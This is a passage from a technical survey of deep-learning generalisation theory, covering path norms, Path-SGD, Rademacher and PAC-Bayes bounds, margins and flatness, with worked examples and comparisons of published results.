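The SiLU function in EfficientNets and the Hardswish function in MobileNet-V3 cause a milder difficulty. They are smooth approximations of the ReLU, but they are not positively homogeneous, so rescaling changes the network's output. Gonon and colleagues think their methods would extend to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

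### Sharing units does not lower the path norm

The path norm does not capture the advantage of letting many later units use the same early features, which is often thought to be why deep networks work well. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that, if width is unlimited, a network in which every hidden unit has only one outgoing weight can compute any given function with the smallest possible path norm. In such a network, the hidden units and the output form a tree.

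The proof turns the network into a tree with the same path norm by copying hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −2 and sends its output to two later units through weights 2 and 3. We can replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights, one feeding each later unit through the original outgoing weight. This changes neither the function nor any path product. Repeating this for all the hidden units gives the tree, which can be very large. If the second of two hidden layers has 4,000 units, every unit in the first layer needs 4,000 copies.

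Weight decay, by contrast, penalises copying. Splitting the unit in this example raises the sum of the squared weights from 18 to 23. Neyshabur and colleagues regard the path norm's lack of incentive to share features as a weakness, since early layers should learn general features that serve many purposes. If shared features do help networks generalise, the path norm cannot explain why, because it is the same for the network that shares them and for the tree that does not.

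### The basis-path norm

The path norm adds up far more numbers than a network has weights, and many of them are redundant. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, illustrate this with one hidden unit that has three inputs and two outputs. It has five weights but six paths. If $P_{ij}$ is the product of the path from input i to output j, then

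$$P_{22} = \frac{P_{12}\,P_{21}}{P_{11}}, \qquad P_{32} = \frac{P_{12}\,P_{31}}{P_{11}}$$

so four of the products determine the other two, provided that $P_{11}$ is not zero. In a fully connected network, the number of independent products is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one free rescaling factor. The network with 125 billion paths has only about 19 million independent ones.

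Zheng and colleagues choose these basis paths by marking fixed positions in each weight matrix, such as the diagonal, and keeping every path with at most one weight outside them. Paths that use only marked weights appear in the denominators of formulas like the ones above, and the other basis paths appear in the numerators. A denominator near zero can make a dependent product very large. For example, if $P_{12}$ = 2, $P_{21}$ = 3 and $P_{11}$ = 0.1, then $P_{22}$ is 60. The basis-path norm is therefore the largest of the values |P| for the numerator paths and |log |P|| for the denominator paths, which is small only if the denominators are close to 1 in absolute value.

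In their MNIST experiments with two hidden layers, test error was lowest at 512 units per layer and rose slightly at widths above 1,024. The path norm kept falling as the layers grew wider, while a measure based on the basis-path norm was also lowest at 512 units. This suggests that redundant paths distort comparisons between widths. But their generalisation theorem starts from a bound that uses the ordinary l2 path norm, then bounds that norm in terms of the basis-path norm, so it cannot give a tighter guarantee than the original bound. The basis-path norm also depends on which weights are marked, so renumbering the hidden units can change it without changing the function or the ordinary path norm.

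The basis-path norm gave modest improvements as a training penalty. On CIFAR-10, a 34-layer ResNet had an average test error of 7.13 per cent without a penalty, 5.71 per cent with weight decay and 5.62 per cent with the basis-path penalty. Combining the penalty with an optimiser that works on the basis paths reduced the error to 5.36 per cent. For a similar network without skip connections, the error was 6.34 per cent with weight decay and 5.99 per cent with the basis-path penalty. To save computation, Zheng and colleagues ignored the penalty's gradient for the marked weights, so the logarithmic part of the norm had no effect in these experiments.

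### Path-SGD

Gradient descent can behave very differently in two networks that differ only by rescaling. For example, a one-unit network with the loss (uv − 1)²/2 has uv = 0.5 at both (u, v) = (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step from the first point moves uv to about 0.56, closer to the target of 1, while one step from the second moves it to about 5.5, far past the target. Smaller steps do not remove the difference, because uv approaches 1 at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is 1.25 at the first point and about 100 at the second.

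Neyshabur and colleagues developed Path-SGD to avoid this dependence and, they hoped, to improve generalisation. Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017) explain in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* that most interpolating minima of a large network would generalise badly, so the optimiser must be favouring the ones that generalise well, and a different optimiser may favour better ones.

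An ordinary gradient step with learning rate η finds the new weights w that minimise

$$\eta\,\langle \nabla \hat L(w^{(t)}),\, w\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w - w^{(t)}\|_2^2$$

where $w^{(t)}$ are the current weights. The first term favours moves that lower the loss, and the second penalises large moves. Path-SGD measures the size of a move by the change in the path products instead, and so replaces the second term by

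$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Phi(w) - \Phi(w^{(t)})\|_p^2$$

The exact minimum is hard to compute because each path product contains several weights. Path-SGD therefore works out the best change to each weight as if the others were fixed, then makes all the changes at once. If only the weight $w_e$ changes, each path through it changes by $w_e - w_e^{(t)}$ times the product of the other weights on the path. The penalty becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma_e (w_e - w_e^{(t)})^2$, where

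$$\gamma_e = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths through } e}\ \prod_{e' \ne e} |w_{e'}|^p\Big)^{2/p}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

$$w_e^{(t+1)} = w_e^{(t)} - \frac{\eta}{\gamma_e}\,\frac{\partial \hat L}{\partial w_e}$$

Rescaling a unit by c divides the gradient for an incoming weight by c and its $\gamma_e$ by c². The step is therefore c times as large, like the weight itself. The same reasoning applies to the outgoing weights, so the original and rescaled networks still compute the same function after the update. In the one-unit example with p = 2, $\gamma_e$ is v² for the weight u and u² for the weight v. From either starting point, one step multiplies both weights by 1.1, and uv becomes 0.605.

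For p = 2, $\gamma_e$ is half the second derivative of the squared path norm with respect to $w_e$. This is the curvature of the path norm, not the training loss, so Path-SGD does not measure or penalise sharpness. Computing $\gamma_e$ for all weights takes about as long as processing one more training example, which adds roughly 1 per cent to the time for a batch of 100.

Neyshabur and colleagues compared Path-SGD with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdaGrad, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They ran each method from both balanced and unbalanced initial weights. To unbalance the weights, they picked a random hidden unit and rescaled it by a random factor, typically around 10, and repeated this 2,000 times. SGD and AdaGrad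 did much worse from the unbalanced start, with errors often off the scale of the plots, while the curves for Path-SGD were identical from both starts.

Starting from balanced weights, Path-SGD often learned faster and sometimes reached a considerably lower test error, although ordinary gradient descent did slightly better on CIFAR-100. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, Path-SGD learned much faster on every data set except MNIST. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to determine.

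A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and applies the same weights at every step, so one path can contain the same weight hundreds of times. In a follow-up paper, *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016) derived a path-based update for shared weights, and dropped a term that took a lot of computation but made little difference in their tests. The table compares plain ReLU networks with and without this update, and includes results for LSTMs, a more complex type of recurrent network. Lower numbers are better.

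| Task | ReLU network, usual training | ReLU network, path-based update | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 750 (squared error) | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| MNIST digits read pixel by pixel (test error) | 7.1% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Penn Treebank text (bits per character) | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
| Wikipedia text (bits per character) | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.52 |

On the adding task, a network that always answered 1 would get an error of 16.7, if the figures are in hundredths. Only the path-based update solved the task at this length, and it failed at a length of 1,000. The improvement on MNIST is less certain than it looks, because earlier work had reached an error of 5.0 per cent with the same kind of ReLU network and ordinary training. On the two text data sets, the path-based update closed more than half of the gap to the LSTM. These results show that a rescaling-invariant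 update can make training easier, but not that a smaller path norm caused the lower test errors.

Neyshabur's thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), places Path-SGD and batch normalisation in one family of methods and proposes intermediate versions. Zhao and colleagues describe a successor, G-SGD, which applies gradient descent directly to the products of the basis paths. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) uses the path-lifting to choose a good rescaling of a network's weights.

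## How does a small path norm limit the gap between training and test error?

A limit on the l1 path norm restricts how well a network can fit random labels, and through the Rademacher complexity this limits the generalisation gap. Suppose there are m training examples, each with D inputs of absolute value at most B. Let $F_r$ be the class of networks that have one output and an l1 path norm of at most r. Its Rademacher complexity is

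$$\mathcal R(F_r) = \mathbb E_\varepsilon\ \sup_{f\in F_r}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \varepsilon_i f(x_i)$$

where the $\varepsilon_i$ are the coin tosses, $\mathbb E_\varepsilon$ averages over them, and the supremum (sup) picks the best fit in the class. If the loss changes by at most L when the output changes by 1, the high-probability bound on the gap becomes $2L\,\mathcal R(F_r)$ plus a term of order 1/√m.

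### The proof for one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi(u_j\cdot x)$, where $u_j$ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit $j$ and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. Its path norm is $\sum_j |v_j|\,\|u_j\|_1$, where $\|u_j\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $u_j$. The proof that a small path norm limits the gap between training and test error has four steps.

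First, rescale every hidden unit so that $\|u_j\|_1 = 1$. This changes neither the function nor the path norm, which becomes $\sum_j |v_j|$.

Second, pull the path norm out of the supremum. A weighted sum is at most the total weight times the largest term, so

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i f(x_i) = \sum_j v_j \sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\phi(u_j\cdot x_i)\ \le\ r \sup_{\|u\|_1\le 1}\Big|\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\phi(u\cdot x_i)\Big|$$

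The right-hand side does not depend on the network's width because it already covers every possible hidden unit.

The third step removes the ReLU by an argument called contraction, which works because the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. We first ignore the absolute value and fix every toss except the one for $x_1$. Let u and u′ be the best units for heads and for tails. Over the two outcomes, $x_1$ contributes a total of $\phi(u\cdot x_1) - \phi(u'\cdot x_1)$, which is at most $|u\cdot x_1 - u'\cdot x_1|$. Since u and u′ can swap roles, the average over the toss is no larger than it would be without the ReLU. Repeating this for each example removes the ReLU everywhere. Restoring the absolute value multiplies the bound by 2, because the sum can be large in either direction and we have to bound both.

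Fourth, bound the linear class that remains. The best u puts all its weight on the one input k for which $|\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_{i,k}|$ is largest. We therefore need the expected maximum of 2D random sums $S_k$, one for each input and each sign. For any positive λ,

$$\mathbb E \max_k S_k\ \le\ \frac1\lambda \log \sum_k \mathbb E\, e^{\lambda S_k}\ \le\ \frac{\log(2D)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda m B^2}{2}$$

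and the best choice of λ gives $B\sqrt{2m\log(2D)}$. Putting the steps together and dividing by m,

$$\mathcal R(F_r)\ \le\ 2rB\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2D)}{m}}$$

The complexity is of order $r\sqrt{\log D/m}$. For MNIST's 60,000 training examples, each with 784 inputs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 0.031r, or 0.28 for a path norm of 9. Doubling the number of inputs would raise the bound by only about 5 per cent.

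The path norm also limits how fast the output changes with the input, but that property alone gives a much weaker guarantee. Gonon and colleagues point out that general bounds for Lipschitz functions shrink only like $m^{-1/D}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples and $D$ is the input dimension. With $D = 784$, halving such a bound takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the path-norm bound.

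### Where the exponential factor in depth comes from

In the paper that introduced the path norm, Neyshabur and colleagues proved a bound for networks of any depth d:

$$\mathcal R(F_r)\ \le\ 2^d\, rB\sqrt{\frac{\log(2D)}{m}}$$

The bound covers any network without loops or biases, including those whose paths differ in length. The proof repeats the steps above from the top layer down. After rescaling, it is optimal to put all the output weight on one unit in the layer below. Contraction then removes that unit's ReLU and multiplies the bound by 2, which leaves a network with one fewer layer. The d − 1 layers of ReLU units therefore give a factor of 2ᵈ⁻¹, and a slightly looser bound on the linear class adds another factor of 2, for a total of 2ᵈ, which exceeds a million for 20 layers.

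Neyshabur and colleagues also showed why a proof that compares one layer with the next has trouble avoiding such a factor. Two functions might have the values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three training examples. Half the first minus half the second is (½, −½, 0), and the ReLU turns this into (½, 0, 0), which no average of the original two can produce. Adding this function raises the complexity by a twelfth. An added layer can therefore increase the complexity even when its weights have norm 1, and the proof has to allow for this at every layer.

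Neyshabur and colleagues obtained a bound without the exponential factor for activation functions with φ(−z) = −φ(z), because the proof then needs no absolute values. However, the usual examples of such functions are not positively homogeneous, so the rescaling that connects layer norms to the path norm fails for them.

### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the factor of 2 per layer but moved it to a place where it does little harm. Since the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, for any positive λ

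$$m\,\mathcal R\ \le\ \frac1\lambda \log\ \mathbb E_\varepsilon \sup_f\ \exp\Big(\lambda \sum_i \varepsilon_i f(x_i)\Big)$$

They then removed ("peeled") the layers one at a time inside the exponential. Each contraction still doubles the expression, but the doubling now sits inside a logarithm, which turns the product 2ᵈ into the sum d log 2. Let M be the product of l1 layer norms from the previous section. Once only the inputs are left, the fourth step of the earlier proof gives

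$$m\,\mathcal R\ \le\ \frac{d\log 2 + \log(2D)}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2B^2m}{2}$$

and the best λ yields

$$\mathcal R\ \le\ MB\sqrt{\frac{2\,(d\log 2 + \log(2D))}{m}}$$

Golowich and colleagues state this with slightly larger constants. The bound depends on the number of inputs only through its logarithm, and a depth of d has the same effect as multiplying the number of inputs by 2ᵈ. With 20 layers and 784 inputs, the factor that multiplies the norm and B/√m falls from about 2.8 million to 6.5.

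The bound still contains the product of layer norms, which can be far larger than the path norm. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, replaced it with the path norm by rescaling first. They rescale until the absolute incoming weights of every unit, including the output, sum to 1, and collect what is left over as a single factor on the inputs. That factor is the path norm. The earlier example network, 2 max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) − max(0, 3x₁), has a path norm of 9 and becomes

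$$f(x) = \tfrac23\,\phi\big(\tfrac13\cdot 9x_1 - \tfrac23\cdot 9x_2\big) - \tfrac13\,\phi(9x_1)$$

A network with path norm r on inputs of size B is therefore equivalent to a network whose layer norms are all 1 on inputs of size rB. Peeling then gives the same bound as before, with r in place of M.

### General architectures

Peeling layer by layer works only for a plain stack of layers, but modern image networks have skip connections and pooling. Gonon and colleagues extended the argument to any ReLU network without loops by peeling off units instead of layers. Before each round they sort the units by type (ReLU, max-pooling or linear), which replaces log 2 with a somewhat larger constant. A limit on the path norm doesn't bound any single weight, because rescaling can make a weight arbitrarily large without changing the path norm. They too therefore normalise each unit's incoming weights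 before peeling.

Suppose the network has k outputs and P kinds of max-pooling unit, each of which pools at most K values (K = 1 if there is no pooling). For B ≥ 1, the expected generalisation gap is then at most

$$\frac{4LrB}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{d\log\big((3+2P)K\big) + \log\Big(\frac{3+2P}{1+P}\,Dk\Big)}$$

Biases add 1 to D, and max-pooling units must not have any. For the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, L is √2. When the pooling units form separate layers that no skip connection bypasses, we can use a sharper argument and count K only once per pooling layer. For a 152-layer ResNet, this lowers the depth part of the square root from about 24 to 13.

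The table compares the bounds, leaving out constant factors.

| Result | Networks covered | Quantity limited | Bound on the complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step proof | One hidden layer, one output | l1 path norm r | $rB\sqrt{\log D/m}$ |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Any network without loops or biases, one output | l1 path norm r | $2^d rB\sqrt{\log D/m}$ |
| Golowich and colleagues | Layered, no biases, one output | Product M of l1 layer norms | $MB\sqrt{(d+\log D)/m}$ |
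| Barron and Klusowski | Layered, one output, biases through a constant input | l1 path norm r | $rB\sqrt{(d+\log D)/m}$ |
| Gonon and colleagues | Any ReLU network without loops, with skip connections, pooling and k outputs | l1 path norm r | $rB\sqrt{(d\log((3+2P)K)+\log(Dk))/m}$ |

These theorems require us to choose r, the limit on the path norm, before training, but ordinary training doesn't limit the path norm. Golowich and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to apply the theorem with r = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, divide the allowed probability of failure among these values, and use the smallest value above the trained network's path norm. This increases r by at most a factor of 2 and adds a small logarithmic term to the bound.

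The bounds can still be large for deep networks despite the mild square root, because the path norm can grow exponentially with depth. If the incoming weights of every unit have an l1 norm of 2, the path norm at depth d is 2ᵈ. In trained ResNets, the bound is so large because of the path norm, not the square root.

### What no bound of this kind can avoid

The bound's dependence on r and m cannot be improved in general. To see why, suppose the first input equals B in every example. The class $F_r$ contains both rφ(x₁) and −rφ(x₁), and the average agreement between the better of the two and the coin tosses is about 0.8rB/√m. A better proof could therefore improve only the square-root factors for depth and input dimension.

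The choice of p = 1 matters just as much. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the l1 path norm is at most the l2 path norm times the square root of the number of paths. A network with d − 1 hidden layers of H units has $DH^{d-1}$ paths, so limiting the l2 path norm gives a bound, though a poor one, when the width is limited, and no bound when the width is unlimited.

A network with two hidden layers can fit any labelling, by +1 or −1, of the 1,024 inputs that consist of ten numbers, each +1 or −1. For each input s, one unit in the first hidden layer computes φ(s·x − 9), which is 1 at x = s and 0 at the other 1,023 inputs. In the second hidden layer, one unit adds up the first-layer units for the inputs labelled +1, and another adds up those for the inputs labelled −1. The output is the first sum minus the second, which equals the label at every input. Counting biases as weights, the l1 path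 norm is 1,024 × 19 = 19,456 and the l2 path norm is √(1,024 × 91), or about 305.

The copying trick from the previous section shrinks the l2 path norm without changing the function. With H copies of each of the two second-layer units, the norm falls to 305/√H, which is below 0.1 for ten million copies. So for any limit on the l2 path norm, however small, some network within that limit fits arbitrary labels. Neyshabur and colleagues prove this for every p above 1. In a network of d layers, copying reduces the path norm needed to fit the labels by a factor of $H^{(d-2)(1-1/p)}$, so each further layer makes the problem worse.

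The paper's theorem applies beyond two layers, with an exception for p = 2 with a single hidden layer. For this exception, the paper cites a kernel method that uses one fixed, infinite hidden layer containing every possible unit. The method does not cover networks whose units can be duplicated. In those networks, duplication can make the l2 path norm arbitrarily small, even with one hidden layer.

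Penalties that add up the weights of all layers have a similar weakness in deep networks. A chain of d units, each with a weight of 2, has a total weight of 2d but multiplies its input by 2ᵈ. Neyshabur and colleagues show that under a limit on the sum of the weights, or on the sum of their squares, the number of examples needed must grow exponentially with depth. The path norm avoids this because it multiplies the weights along each path, which gives 2ᵈ for this chain.

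The upper and lower bounds for classification with l1 path norms still differ. The memorising network above needs a path norm of 19 per example, which suggests that a number of examples proportional to r might suffice for a fixed number of inputs. The Rademacher bound requires a number proportional to r². Neyshabur and colleagues think the dependence on the norm can probably be improved, but not by bounding the Rademacher complexity of the network's real-valued output.

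### Why classification needs the margin

The bounds so far require a loss that changes gradually with the output. The classification error does not, since a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The standard solution is the ramp loss, which is 1 when the margin is negative and falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value γ. It is never smaller than the classification error, and its slope is 1/γ. By contraction, the path norm in the bound is then divided by γ:

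$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma\ +\ C\,\frac{r}{\gamma\sqrt m}$$

where C stands for the factors that depend on the inputs and the architecture. Gonon and colleagues prove a version of this for their general networks. A larger γ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more training examples fall short of the required margin.

We need to divide by γ because the scale of the scores does not affect the predicted class. If we multiply the output weights by 10, the network makes the same predictions, but its path norm and all its margins are ten times as large. Rescaling hidden units cannot undo this, since it leaves the scores unchanged. A bound that used only the path norm would therefore be false for classification, as we could shrink the output weights of any classifier until its path norm was nearly zero. *Explaining generalization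 in deep learning* (2021) describes the opposite error, a bound that contains the margin but no norms. Such a bound fails because we can enlarge the weights until every training margin exceeds any given γ. The ratio r/γ is the same for all these versions of one classifier.

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet, an early image network, on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels, without weight decay or batch normalisation. The raw margins had similar distributions in both cases, although only the network with real labels had learned anything useful. After division by a norm-based measure of complexity, the margins with random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins on MNIST, an easier task, were much larger than those on CIFAR-10. During training, the weights kept growing after the generalisation gap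 had levelled off, but the normalised margins stabilised. These experiments used spectral norms instead of the path norm, so they support normalising margins but not the path norm in particular.

### Products of layer norms

The measure that Bartlett and colleagues used comes from their own bound, which is the best-known alternative to the path norm. The spectral norm $\|W\|_\sigma$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Their spectral complexity is

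$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d \|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d \Big(\frac{\|W_i - Z_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the Euclidean lengths of the rows, one for each unit, and the $Z_i$ are reference matrices fixed in advance. They can be zero, the identity for a ResNet, or the initial weights. With the initial weights, the sum measures distance from initialisation. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound on the test error contains a term equal to the spectral complexity times the typical Euclidean length of the inputs, divided by γ√m. The proof approximates the whole class of networks by a finite list and counts the entries needed, rather than peeling off layers.

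With $Z_i = 0$, the spectral complexity does not change when we rescale whole layers, but it does when we rescale single units. The network from the previous section that always outputs zero has a path norm of 0, but its product of spectral norms is a million.

The path norm can also be much larger than the spectral complexity, so neither is always the smaller of the two. One example is a network with ten layers of 64 units in which every weight is 1/8 or −1/8, with signs chosen so that each matrix preserves the length of every vector. All the spectral norms are 1, and the spectral complexity is about 2,000. Each layer multiplies the sum over paths by 8, so the l1 path norm to a single output is 8¹⁰, or about a billion. Bartlett and colleagues measure inputs by their Euclidean length, which can be eight times their largest entry, but this hardly narrows the difference.

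Golowich and colleagues point out that the second factor of the spectral complexity is at least $d^{3/2}$ when $Z_i = 0$, because every ratio in the sum is at least 1. Even if the product of spectral norms stays constant, the bound becomes vacuous once the depth reaches the order of $m^{1/3}$, or about 37 layers for 50,000 examples. They proved a bound with a factor of only $\sqrt{d}$ by using the Frobenius norm of each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

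Under stronger conditions, Golowich and colleagues removed the explicit dependence on depth. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, at least one layer's weight matrix must be close to rank 1. A rank-1 layer passes on a single number, so the network is nearly a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, and the complexity of such functions does not depend on how many layers compute them. The resulting bound decreases more slowly with the sample size $m$, at order $m^{-1/4}$. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are demanding, since a Frobenius norm of 2 in each of $d$ layers already makes the product $2^d$.

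They also proved lower bounds for this family of measures. If we limit only the norms of the separate layers, the complexity must generally depend on their product, and if we limit only the spectral norms, it can grow like the square root of the width. For depths above 1, the construction needs activation functions that act on a whole layer at once, so it does not cover ReLU networks. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) later showed that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others is enough to remove the dependence on width.

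### Training with a path-norm penalty

For networks with one hidden layer, recent results go beyond the gap and bound the distance between the trained network and the true function. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, study regression with noisy labels. The network minimises the mean squared error on the training data plus a multiple of its l1 path norm. They assume that the true function is smooth enough to lie in the Barron space, which contains the functions that a possibly infinite hidden layer can represent with a finite path norm. With high probability, the mean squared distance to the true function is then at most of order

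$$m^{-\frac{D+3}{2D+3}}\log m$$

The network needs at least about $m^{D/(2D+3)}$ hidden units, or roughly 400 for a million examples ($m = 10^6$) and ten inputs ($D = 10$). There is no upper limit, so extra width does not weaken the guarantee.

Li and colleagues also proved that, when the inputs are uniformly distributed and the noise is Gaussian, no method can improve on this rate over the whole Barron space by more than a logarithmic factor. For ten input dimensions, the rate's exponent is 0.565, compared with 0.545 in a 2024 bound for the same norm and 0.5 in older work. Halving the error takes about 3.4 times as much data with an exponent of 0.565, and 4 times as much with 0.5. The advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, and with 784 dimensions the exponent is 0.501.

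Rougher functions are harder to learn. If the true function has bounded derivatives only up to order α, where α is a whole number below (D + 3)/2, the exponent is 2α/(2α + D). With ten inputs (D = 10) and α = 2, the exponent is 0.29, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data. This rate is also the best possible up to a logarithmic factor.

The theorem describes the exact minimum of the penalised loss, which gradient descent may not find. Neyshabur and colleagues give a reason to expect that finding it will be hard. Under certain assumptions from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn every classifier that a one-hidden-layer network represents with a margin of 1, once the allowed path norm grows faster than the number of inputs.

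## How does flatness enter a bound on test error?

The bounds in the previous section depend on the size of the weights, not the shape of the training loss. Flatness usually enters through a PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns the average error of networks with random noise added to their weights. Vardhan and colleagues describe another common approach, minima stability. Gradient descent with a large step size can settle only at flat minima, so this approach tries to bound the generalisation gap of all flat minima at once. This has worked in particular cases where flat minima have small weights.

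### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Let P be the prior, fixed before the data are seen, and let Q be the distribution of the learned weights w with random noise ν added. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. It is zero when they are the same and grows as Q puts more of its probability where P has little.

The proof starts with one fixed weight setting. Let Δ be the amount by which its expected error on new data exceeds its training error, or zero if it does not. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that Δ is at least t by $e^{-2mt^2}$, where m is the number of training examples, so the average of $e^{2(m-1)\Delta^2}$ over random training sets is at most m. The same bound holds when we also average over weights drawn from P, because P does not depend on the data. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of $e^{2(m-1)\Delta^2}$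 over P for the actual training set is at most m/δ.

To get from P to Q, we use a general inequality that holds for any function g of the weights:

$$\mathbb E_Q[g]\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb E_P[e^g]$$

Setting $g = 2(m-1)\Delta^2$ and taking the square root gives

$$\mathbb E_Q[\Delta]\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

This holds for every Q at once, including one that we choose after training.

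### Splitting the bound into sharpness and norm

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues start from a version with looser constants. They add and subtract the training error of the weights without noise, which gives

$$\mathbb E_\nu[L(w+\nu)]\ \le\ \hat L(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb E_\nu[\hat L(w+\nu)]-\hat L(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m}}$$

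where L is the expected error on new data. The middle term is where flatness comes in, since it is small if the training error barely rises under noise.

The simplest choice is a Gaussian prior centred at zero, with standard deviation s for every weight, and Gaussian noise with the same s. The divergence is then $\|w\|_2^2/(2s^2)$, and the last term becomes

$$4\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2s^2}+\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}\right)}$$

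For a network with $\|w\|_2^2 = 1{,}000$, trained on 50,000 examples, and δ = 0.05, setting s = 0.1 gives a divergence of 50,000 and a last term of about 4, so the bound is vacuous. Setting s = 1 reduces the divergence to 500 and the last term to about 0.41, but the bound is then informative only if the training error stays low under this much noise.

The factor of 4 is part of the problem. The formula derived above gives about 0.71 and 0.07 instead. Neyshabur and colleagues also state a sharper version for noisy networks that make few training mistakes. If the noisy networks make none, this version limits their test error at s = 1 to about 2 per cent. Because the constants are loose, Neyshabur and colleagues prefer to plot sharpness against divergence for many noise levels rather than add the two terms.

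Better constants do not help the network tolerate noise. If the network has a million weights, a typical weight is about 0.03, so noise with s = 1 is about 30 times as large. If the noise is only as large as a typical weight, the divergence is half the number of weights, or 500,000, and even the tighter formula gives about 2.2. An informative bound of this kind therefore needs a network that still works when the noise is several times larger than its weights. This is possible because random noise spreads over all directions, and the loss may be steep in only a few of them.

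The Hessian shows how the two terms trade off. For small noise around a minimum, the quadratic approximation gives an expected sharpness of $s^2T/2$, where T is the Hessian trace. If we ignore the logarithm, the sum of the two terms is smallest when $s^3 = 4\|w\|_2/(T\sqrt{2m})$, and its value there is

$$3\left(\frac{T\,\|w\|_2^2}{m}\right)^{1/3}$$

In the example, a trace of 50 gives 3, which is vacuous, and a trace of 0.05 gives 0.3. We can't choose s freely after training, but we can try a list of values fixed in advance, which adds a small logarithmic term to the bound. The bound depends on the product of the trace and the squared norm, so a flat minimum with large weights may have no better guarantee than a sharp one with small weights.

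Neither the norm of the weights nor the rise in error under noise can limit the test error alone, because in a classifier without biases we can make either one as small as we like without changing any prediction. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes the norm ten times as large, but noise at level s now has the effect that noise at level s/10 had before, so the error rises less under noise. Dividing the weights by 10 shrinks the norm and makes the error rise more.

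### Rescaling changes both terms

Adding the norm does not remove the problem with rescaling, because the noise has the same size in every direction. In the one-unit network v max(0, ux) with loss (uv − 1)²/2, the expected sharpness at an interpolating minimum is very nearly

$$\tfrac12\left(s^2(u^2+v^2)+s^4\right)$$

and the divergence is $(u^2+v^2)/(2s^2)$. With s = 0.1, rescaling (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) raises the expected sharpness from 0.01 to 0.5 and the divergence from 100 to about 5,000.

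The bound is true at both points but much weaker at the second. The theorem holds for all weight settings at once, so we could apply it at the best rescaling if it bounds the error of the trained network itself. We could not do this if it bounds the error of noisy versions of the network, because those also differ between the two points.

Neyshabur and colleagues suggest noise that depends on the size of each weight, with standard deviation $s_i = \alpha|w_i|+\beta$. The divergence is then $\sum_i w_i^2/(2s_i^2)$. With β = 0, the noise scales with the weights, so rescaling changes neither term. However, this formula assumes that the prior has the same standard deviations as the noise. These depend on the trained weights, whereas the theorem requires a prior fixed before seeing the data. Also, when β = 0, every non-zero weight contributes the same amount, 1/(2α²), so the divergence is proportional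 to the number of non-zero weights. Later rescaling-invariant bounds need a different construction.

### From noisy weights to the trained network

Users run the trained network without noise, and the theorem so far says nothing about its error. In principle the noise could even improve the network's predictions on new data. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, close this gap with the margin. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every output score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then

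$$L_0(w)\ \le\ \hat L_\gamma(w) + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+\nu\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}$$

where $L_0$ is the classification error on new data and $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most γ.

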